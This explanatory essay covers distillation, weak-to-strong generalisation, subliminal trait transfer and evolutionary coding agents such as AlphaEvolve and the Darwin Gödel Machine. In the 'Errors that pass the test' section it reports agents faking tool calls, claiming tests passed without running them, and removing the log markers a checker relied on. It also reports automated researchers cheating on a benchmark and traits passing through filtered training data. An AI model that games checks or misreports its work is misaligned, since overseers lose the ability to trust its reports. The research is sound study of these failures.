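Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained transformers with 50 million parameters on written records of human chess games from Lichess. Each model learned to predict the next character of a record, without seeing a board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300, and a third from those up to 1500. The researchers then rated each model by playing it against the chess program Stockfish at three levels, with 100 games at each.

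The results depended on the *temperature* $\tau$, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its output. In its standard form, a model that gives move $y$ a probability of $p(y)$ plays it with probability proportional to

$$p(y)^{1/\tau}.$$

At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as it predicts a human would. At a temperature near zero, it almost always plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability. At 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, higher than that of any player in their training data. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass its teachers.

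Suppose that in some position 40% of weak players find the good move, 30% make one blunder and 30% another. A model trained to imitate them finds the good move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, 90% of the time at 0.1, and practically always at 0.001. Low temperature therefore works like a vote among all the players in the data, but requires only one call to the model.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 can't beat its best teacher, because its average score is the average of the teachers' scores. Lowering the temperature can combine different kinds of knowledge. For example, suppose four experts each know a different one of four subjects and guess among ten answers in the other three. Each expert is right 32.5% of the time. On any question, one expert knows the answer and three guess, so the right answer gets 32.5% of their combined responses and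 each wrong answer gets 7.5%. A low-temperature student of all four would always be right because it would pick the most common answer.

This works only because the experts guess when they don't know. If the other three shared a misconception, the wrong answer would win with 75%. In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Cunningham (2023) gives the example of a model that learns the typical answer to each question. It will discuss water like a hydrologist, because hydrologists write much of the text about water, but it will discuss astrology like an astrologer.

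The third chess model probably failed to improve because its data had too little variety. In positions that came up often, the players' moves varied less as the rating limit rose. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 who does the same. This is plausible, but they could compare only three sets of games, and most middle-game positions occur just once, so nobody can measure how much players' moves vary there.

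The improvement came mainly from avoiding bad mistakes in a few positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the weakest model's chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The model chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. Zhang and colleagues think this shows that errors were removed, not that a model can find ideas its teachers couldn't.

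### Labels with random mistakes

A single teacher is enough if its mistakes vary. Suppose it picks one of $K$ answers at random with probability $\rho$, and otherwise gives the right one. With unlimited data, the usual distillation loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data:

$$p(\text{right}) = 1-\rho+\frac{\rho}{K}, \qquad p(\text{each wrong answer}) = \frac{\rho}{K}.$$

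The right answer is more probable than any other answer by $1-\rho$, so it remains the most probable unless every label is random. In the card example, there are $K = 64$ possible destinations. If the teacher answers at random 90% of the time, it gives the right destination 11.4% of the time and each other destination 1.4% of the time. A student that always gives its most probable answer is then always right, although its teacher is right only about one time in nine. This is probably how Möhn's student outperformed its overseer.

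Numerical answers work in a similar way. If $n$ answers $a_i$ to a question have the average $\bar a$ and the true answer is $a$, then

$$\frac1n\sum_i (a_i-a)^2 = (\bar a-a)^2 + \frac1n\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2.$$

Distillation averages out the part of the error that varies between labels but keeps the part they share. Suppose the correct answer is 100 and the labels are 90, 105 and 120. Their average squared error is 175, of which 25 comes from their average being 5 too high and 150 comes from their spread. A student trained on them to minimise squared error learns to answer 105, which leaves a squared error of 25.

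A real student fits a rule to many questions, so it can correct even a teacher that always gives the same wrong answer to a question, as long as the teacher's mistakes on different questions are unrelated. If the mistakes follow a rule, the student may learn that rule instead of correcting them.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this difference directly in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their student was a simple classifier that answered science questions using features taken from a language model. Its teachers used only some of those features, so the student could reproduce any mistake they made. After training on 13,000 of a teacher's labels, the student was hardly more accurate than the teacher. The researchers then trained the student on correct labels, with enough flipped at random to match the teachers' accuracy. This time the student became much more accurate than its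 labels.

A further test added random flips to the labels of a teacher that used 300 features. The student ended up about as accurate as that teacher had been before the flips. It had removed the added noise but kept the teacher's own mistakes.

### Weak teachers and strong students

That experiment was a small part of an OpenAI project on a problem IDA also tries to solve, which is how people can supervise models more capable than they are. Burns and colleagues replaced the people with a weak language model. They trained the weak model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a much stronger model from the GPT-4 family on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on correct answers. They measured the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

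$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{strong model trained on correct answers} - \text{teacher}}.$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the strong model trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Effect of changes to the method |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | With the weakest teacher and largest student, a term for confidence raised it from about 25% to nearly 80% |
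| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, over 40% for some small gaps | Training through models of intermediate size helped, especially for large students |
| Predicting which ChatGPT replies people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | 30–40% with extra training on the replies and stopping at the best moment |

The confidence term reinforced the student's own predictions even when they contradicted the labels. This helped because the strong model already knew a lot about the language tasks. Where a model is confidently wrong, the same method could entrench the error, as training on majority votes can. To stop training at the best moment, the researchers had to check the student against correct answers, which a real supervisor of a stronger model wouldn't have.

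The students did copy their teachers' mistakes. In many cases, a student agreed with its teacher more often than the teacher was right. If a teacher is right 70% of the time and its student agrees with it 80% of the time, the student must copy the teacher's wrong answer on at least 10% of questions. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy on ChatGPT replies often rose and then fell before the student had gone through the data once.

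Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. But Burns and colleagues warn that a model trained on huge amounts of human writing may become very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say, including the mistakes. Their students may also have seen many of the answers during their original training. To partly check for this, they used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to teach a newer image model that had never trained on labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2%, and the same model trained on correct labels 74.9%, so the student closed about 42% of the gap between the other two.

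These figures are now mainly of historical interest. In April 2026, a team of automated AI researchers recovered 97% of the gap in a weak-to-strong test, according to the research roundup *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026).

In all these experiments, the information that corrected the teacher's errors came from what the student had already learned. IDA reverses the relationship between teacher and student, because the overseer is supposed to be stronger than the model it trains. The 2023 results would matter most if developers switched to a larger base model between rounds.

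### When more labels make the student worse

When label noise is random, more labels always help eventually, because each label's error is independent of the others. A trained teacher's errors are fixed by its parameters, so more labels let the student copy those errors more exactly. The simplest case is a linear teacher with 100 parameters. A hundred of its predictions are normally enough to determine all 100, and a linear student that fits those predictions becomes an exact copy of the teacher.

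Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that in linear regression a student beats its teacher only if the number of labels lies in an intermediate range. With too few, it doesn't learn enough, and with too many, it inherits the teacher's noise. Training length can matter in the same way. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed a small neural network student that, with plenty of data, corrected wrong labels early on but could get worse again if trained for too long.

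Inside the useful range, a student can become almost perfect even when its teacher's labels are barely better than coin flips. Wu and Sahai (2025) prove this in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* for a student that has enough labels and could reproduce every one of its teacher's mistakes. Their proof requires the student's features to bring out the true distinction more strongly than the teacher's do. It also requires the student to have far more features than labels, so the labels never fully determine the teacher's rule.

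*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that, in the networks it studies, the student's error can fall in proportion to the square of the teacher's. Cutting the teacher's error to a tenth would then cut the student's to about a hundredth. The paper also identifies conditions under which the student doesn't improve on its teacher.

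Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, conclude that a student is more likely to beat its teacher if it comes close to the teacher's posterior mean, which is roughly the average of the teachers that the same kind of training could have produced. Such a student would lose errors that arose by chance in one training run but keep those that the training tends to produce every time. The remaining errors can do a lot of damage on unfamiliar questions, where confidently wrong labels can completely destabilise a student, according to earlier evidence cited in *Trust Functions* (2026). The paper proposes using the teacher's internal activations to decide which labels to trust.

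### A preference hidden in numbers

Checking the labels against an answer key would reveal all the mistakes described so far. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a kind of transfer that this check would miss, which they called *subliminal learning*.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model. It has four steps:

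1. The researchers instruct the teacher to love an animal, such as cats, and then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. A filter discards any response that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining responses, without the instruction about the animal.
4. They ask this student about its favourite animal, using 50 different questions and 100 answers to each.

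When the teacher's animal was the wolf, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% if the students trained and answered with Qwen's standard opening instruction, and to as much as 97.9% if the instruction told them they were ChatGPT. There was no effect when the animal was the dolphin. The results depended heavily on how the researchers trained and questioned the students. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The effect was weak if that set was too small or too large, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's parameters. Students trained with Qwen's standard instruction but questioned without it mentioned wolves only about 13% of the time.

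Nief and colleagues therefore call subliminal learning fragile and an artifact of LoRA. "Artifact" now looks too strong, because Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) produced the effect in a small model while training all its parameters.

The numbers seem to carry the preference partly through how often each one appears. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the teacher's responses with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. Students trained on these lists still showed 40% to 92% of the original effect in one family of models and 5% to 36% in another. Each list could look ordinary because the signal lies in small differences across thousands of lists.

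Students can also pick up a teacher's preference from ordinary prose. *You Didn't Have to Say it Like that* (2026) describes students trained on a teacher's paraphrases, which the researchers had strictly filtered for faithfulness to the original text. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

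### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains part of the effect. Suppose teacher and student both start with parameters $\theta_0$. The teacher takes a small step that lowers its own loss $L_T$, which might measure how little it likes owls:

$$\Delta_T = -\varepsilon\,\nabla L_T(\theta_0).$$

For any input, this changes the teacher's output by about $J\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to each parameter. A student that takes one small gradient step towards the new output, with squared error as its loss, moves by $\Delta_S = \eta J^\top J\Delta_T$. Its effect on the teacher's loss is

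$$\nabla L_T \cdot \Delta_S = -\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \le 0.$$

Whatever the input, a small enough step never moves the student away from the teacher's preference, and usually moves it closer. More examples don't cancel the effect, because each one either pushes the student toward that preference or doesn't push it at all. If the student had started with different parameters, the difference in outputs would also reflect everything else that separates the two models, and the step could move the student either toward the preference or away from it.

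The theorem covers only one small training step. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) studied complete training runs of a small network with ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits using only the ten digit outputs. A student with the same random starting parameters was trained only on images of random noise, to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs. Over 100 runs, the student recognised an average of 55% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing.

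The updates that trained the student to copy the meaningless outputs were almost unrelated to those that would have improved digit recognition, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). But the similarity was positive at 78% of steps, and the tiny effects added up. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each update that helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the meaningless outputs as well as before. They could do this only because they knew which ability to look for, so a developer who suspects no particular trait wouldn't know what to remove.

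How much of a teacher's error a student inherits also depends on which outputs the student copies. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures, then trained students to match only its answers about handwritten digits. A student with a narrow, simple network showed 41% of the teacher's confusion, but students with convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, showed almost none. In the convolutional networks, the teacher's change hardly affected its answers about digits, so $J\Delta_T$ was close to zero in the relevant direction.

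Tang and colleagues measured how much the starting point matters in language models. They trained students on a teacher's numbers under many settings and counted how often a student showed a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any control student did.

| Student's relation to the teacher | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
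| Same starting parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different family of models | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer can therefore occur without a shared starting point, but it is much weaker. In the other family tested, sharing the same training text mattered at least as much as sharing the same starting parameters.

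*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how this happens in language models. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activations mostly in one direction, and training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of its preference for cats. Other models represent cats with different directions, so they learn little from the same numbers.

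Developers might use this as a safeguard by training a model of a different family on the overseer's answers and checking whether it behaves differently from the main student. IDA's usual arrangement lacks this protection because each model starts from the one that helped produce its training targets. Voting among copies of that model is unlikely to remove the trait, since they all share it.

### Ten rounds of hidden transfer

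Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) repeated the number experiment over ten generations in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded every response that contained a word. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining responses, and that copy then wrote the numbers for the next copy. They ran three such chains.

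The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers to questions about choosing an animal, while the first teacher always did. The next generation mentioned them 55.6% of the time, and the rate then fell by only about a tenth each round, to 21.1% in the tenth generation. Two of the three chains started from teachers the researchers had picked because most of their responses passed the filter, so a typical teacher might pass on less.

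Each student started again from the original model, which lacked the preference, and this probably caused at least some of the decline. Vo and colleagues think a trait might grow in a chain without these restarts, which would be closer to IDA, but they didn't test one.

A student could also have the preference without showing it in its answers. When the researchers removed Qwen's standard opening instruction, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls in 180 answers, although their activations still differed from the original model's in the direction typical of teachers with the owl preference. The researchers then took the average difference in activations between a tenth-generation student and the original model and added it to the original model's activations. At the strongest setting, and with no opening instruction, the original model mentioned owls in 19% of its answers.

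## Programs and agents improved by explicit selection

The owl preference survived ten generations partly because nothing in the chain tested for it. Several recent systems test every variant they produce and use the scores to decide which ones to build on, so they are much closer to evolution than IDA is. Selection has brought them large gains, but it has also rewarded some errors.

### AlphaEvolve

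*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system of the same name that uses language models to improve computer programs. The user supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and a function that scores programs automatically. At each step, the system takes a parent program from a database, shows it to a language model along with other programs and their scores, and gets back changes. It then runs and scores the changed program and adds it to the database. The database steers the search towards high-scoring programs but also keeps programs of different kinds, so the search doesn't settle on one idea too soon. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this process to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations and the scoring function measuring fitness.

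AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices using 48 multiplications, the first improvement in 56 years. The school method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, Google's language model, and it also helped speed up the training of later Gemini models. It found a way to speed up a key operation in that training by an average of 23%, which cut total training time by 1%.

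Novikov and colleagues tested what evolution contributed by giving the language model the same starting program every time instead of reusing earlier programs. This version did clearly worse than the full system on both problems they tried, with the same computing budget. A version that used only a small language model also did worse on the matrix problem.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

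*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a coding agent, a language model with tools for reading, editing and running code. The agent edits its own code, which includes its tools and its way of working, while the language model inside it stays the same. The researchers started from a single agent and produced 80 new ones, one after another. For each, a second model read the logs of a parent agent's failures and suggested an improvement, which the parent then wrote into a copy of its own code. They tested each new agent on ten programming tasks, then on more if it did well. They kept every agent that could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

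The system picks parents at random, with weights that depend on the agent's score $\alpha$ (between 0 and 1) and its number of working offspring $n$:

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}.$$

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no offspring is about ten times as likely to be picked as one that solves 20%. Once the better agent has nine working offspring, the two are about equally likely.

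The best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and the first agent solved 20%. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always branches from the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
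| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Removing the archive reduced improvement the most. Each new agent then came from the latest one that could still edit code, whatever its score. This single line of descent involved almost no selection, so the covariance term in the Price equation could contribute almost nothing, and the agents hardly improved. This is only indirect evidence about IDA, because amplification in IDA is supposed to make each target better than the current model's own answer.

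Stricter selection also did worse than the full system. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored lower than their own parents, and a search that always branched from the top scorer would probably have abandoned them. Self-modification mattered less than the archive. When the first agent made all the changes, the system still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. These comparisons seem to be based on one run each, although three runs of the full system on Polyglot gave similar results.

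Some of the measured gain came from choosing the best agent on a small set of tasks. The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used for selection but 30.7% on the whole benchmark, while the first agent scored about 14% on both. The improvements also transferred unevenly. The best SWE-bench agent solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, twice the first agent's share, and its SWE-bench score rose to 59.5% with a newer Claude model. But the best Polyglot agent beat the first agent by little more than one percentage point when it ran on either of two Claude models.

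### Mutations from a trained model

Biological mutations are random, and most of those that have an effect are harmful. In AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, the mutations come from a language model trained on code that people had written, tested and corrected. That training distilled the results of much human trial and error into the model, so these systems combine distillation with selection. FunSearch, a predecessor of AlphaEvolve that used small language models, needed millions of samples, whereas thousands are enough for AlphaEvolve. Better proposals probably explain much of this difference, though the two systems differ in other ways too.

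Copying is also exact. An unchanged program loses nothing however long it stays in the database, so Eigen's error threshold doesn't limit its length.

A trained model also tends to make certain kinds of changes, which narrows the range of variants. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 121 runs of four other systems of this type, each with 100 steps. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines of code the model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier in the same lineage. The most common change was to adjust a number, such as a step size, although new program structures and faster code were more likely to raise the score.

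Much of the progress made late in evolutionary runs on mathematical problems did not require evolution. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs and tuned only their numerical settings, using a standard optimiser with 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program matched or beat the best one from the complete run.

### Errors that pass the test

Selection acts on a fault only through the score. Suppose a share $x$ of programs have some fault, and the search reuses them $w$ times as often as the others. Ignoring new mutations, the share in the next round is

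$$x' = \frac{wx}{wx+1-x}.$$

A fault might initially be present in 10% of programs. If it lowers the score enough to make $w$ 0.5, only 0.01% of programs have it after ten rounds. If the test doesn't detect the fault, $w$ is 1 and the share stays at 10%, apart from random variation. If the fault raises the score and $w$ is 1.5, the share grows to 87% in ten rounds.

The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a clear example of a fault that raised the score. Its agents sometimes pretended to use a tool, for instance by writing that all tests had passed without running any. Zhang and colleagues ran a separate search for agents that didn't do this. The agent's code put markers in the log whenever it really used a tool, and a checker treated any markers in the model's own text as a sign that it was pretending. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by finding and removing fake tool calls. Another got a perfect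 2 after two modifications without solving the problem. It had stopped logging the markers, against its instructions, so the checker had nothing to detect. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and this kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see it.

More searching makes a flawed test riskier. If each new variant has a 1% chance of exploiting the score in this way, a search through 100 variants has a 63% chance of finding at least one exploit, and a search through 1,000 is almost certain to find one.

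Penalising the wrong thing can also hide a fault. If developers penalise a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty either by giving up shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. If it only stops mentioning them, the developers lose the evidence they would have used to notice the problem.

Faults can spread without any cheating if the test is too narrow. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs from programming contests on hidden test cases. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems checked. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve raised its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden cases, while another system gained 1,606. KataGo's weakness similarly lasted because self-play almost never tested it.

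AlphaEvolve's developers dealt with some of these risks without relying on the score, in two cases where people knew what kind of error to rule out. In the first, they used AlphaEvolve to write a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule only ranks machines that can already run the job, so a bad rule can waste capacity but can't assign a job to an unsuitable machine. In the second, AlphaEvolve sped up part of a language model's code. The loop tested each change on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every input.

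### The cost of an outer loop

One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. Two variants, one without an archive and one in which the first agent made all the changes, cost $10,000 each. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost $350, and about half of the 80 new agents could edit code well enough to be tested this way, so testing probably made up most of the $22,000. AlphaEvolve can use 100 hours of computing on a single candidate.

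When the thing being selected is a neural network, an evolutionary outer loop can cost 100 to 1,000 times as much as the gradient training inside it. This is the wastefulness that Gwern described in the slow level of two-level learning. One rule proposed in 2026 is meant to show in advance when the outer loop isn't worth building. Developers first try several cheap methods, including one that makes a single calculation from the network's gradients. They then compute

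$$R = \frac{s}{G},$$

where $s$ is the gain from the best single calculation and $G$ is the largest gain from any cheap method. If $R$ is at least 90%, they skip the outer loop. If the single calculation improves accuracy by 9.5 points and the best cheap method by 10, $R$ is 95% and they stop there.

In the two cases analysed so far, both from one laboratory, $R$ was close to 1. One check used 50 to 70 hours of GPU time and avoided an estimated 400 or more. This evidence is thin. $G$ covers only low-compute methods, so a high $R$ doesn't show that the outer loop would have failed, and the developers couldn't find out because they then abandoned the loop. Simple tuning succeeded in the programs that Pelleriti and colleagues examined, which is better evidence that a low-compute method can replace at least the later part of a search.

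### Improving the test as well

A fixed test stops being useful once all the good candidates get about the same score. In 2026, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues proposed the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which improves the evaluators along with the agents. (The name comes from a biological hypothesis that species evolve against each other, as when predators and prey both get faster.)

The system keeps its evaluator fixed for a period, because scores would be meaningless if it changed constantly. At the end of the period, the system compares the current evaluator with new ones on an unchanging set of real examples with known answers. It adopts a new evaluator only if that evaluator is better by a cautious estimate that allows for luck. It then erases the old evaluator's scores. In a control run that kept them, the new evaluator hardly changed the ranking of agents. Each period is twice as long as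 the one before, which keeps the amount of rescoring proportional to the length of the search.

The largest gains came in writing research papers, for which no exact test exists. Iacob and colleagues had four automated reviewers judge the papers. On average, the reviewers accepted 21.8% of papers from a writer evolved against a fixed evaluator and 38.8% from one evolved with the new method at similar cost. One reviewer came from the new system itself. Without that reviewer, the averages are 25.7% and 42%, so most of the improvement remains. But the strictest of the other three accepted only 1% of the first writer's papers and 2% of the second's. In writing mathematical proofs, the best evolved agent had a slightly higher average score than a hand-built system but earned full marks less often, on 48.3% of attempts compared with 55%.

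Without the fixed examples, writers and reviewers built from the same language model could come to agree on a style that impresses both and has little to do with good research. The examples reduce this risk but don't remove it, because they test the reviewer only on papers like those in the set. Better writers will produce different papers, and on those one model is again judging another's work without an outside check. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewer is limited to what the fixed set can measure, and they suggest adding other goals and using the examples only as a safeguard. Their old reviewers accepted machine-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. The researchers had to notice this bias before they could correct it, which they did by rewarding new reviewers for catching machine-written papers that the old ones had accepted.

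### Alignment research with a benchmark

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten alignment problems in small open models. These problems already had tests, and they included deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. An agent proposed a method and used it to train the small model for about half an hour, and then a separate program scored the trained model. The agents could see each other's results and build on them.

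For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{new score}-\text{old score}}{1-\text{old score}}.$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. If a method achieves 90% on two benchmarks and 0% on a third, its ordinary average is 60%, but its geometric mean is zero. A method also failed if it clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

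The best methods achieved from 26% of the possible improvement (for sycophancy) to 96% (for exploiting flawed goals). On all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. About three quarters of the methods trained the small model on some of its own output, and the rules forbade copying answers from a stronger model. So a model can learn a lot from its own answers when an outside test is used to choose how to train on them.

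Twenty-eight experienced researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't revise it after seeing results. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and the measurement error had a standard deviation of three points, the top score would be about eight points too high through luck. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance.

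An earlier experiment shows how a winning method can depend on the test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the weak-to-strong test in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working as automated researchers, recovered 97% of the gap. Two human researchers had recovered only 23% in seven days. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the method produced no statistically significant improvement. One agent had noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and trained the strong model on that answer. Anthropic disqualified the entry because the purpose was to learn from the teacher.

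### Judging proposals without one

Many research proposals can't be scored in half an hour, so someone has to judge which are worth trying. Anthropic suggests that agents may not need much of this judgment if they can run many cheap experiments, because trying many ideas could make up for a poor sense of which ones will work. But this requires a test that can score every experiment, and Chen and colleagues point out that some alignment failures have no benchmark because they are new or seemed too minor in weaker models to measure.

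A weak judge adds little to a search. Suppose 64 proposals compete in a six-round knockout and the judge picks the better of each pair 60% of the time. The best proposal wins with probability $0.6^6$, or 4.7%, compared with 1.6% if the winner is drawn at random. If the judge is right 80% of the time, the best proposal's chance is 26%. If the judge is a model, asking it about each pair many times would help only if its mistakes varied from one attempt to the next. Training it to agree with experts would at best reproduce their judgment. Researchers would still have to carry out the chosen proposals to find out whether they work.
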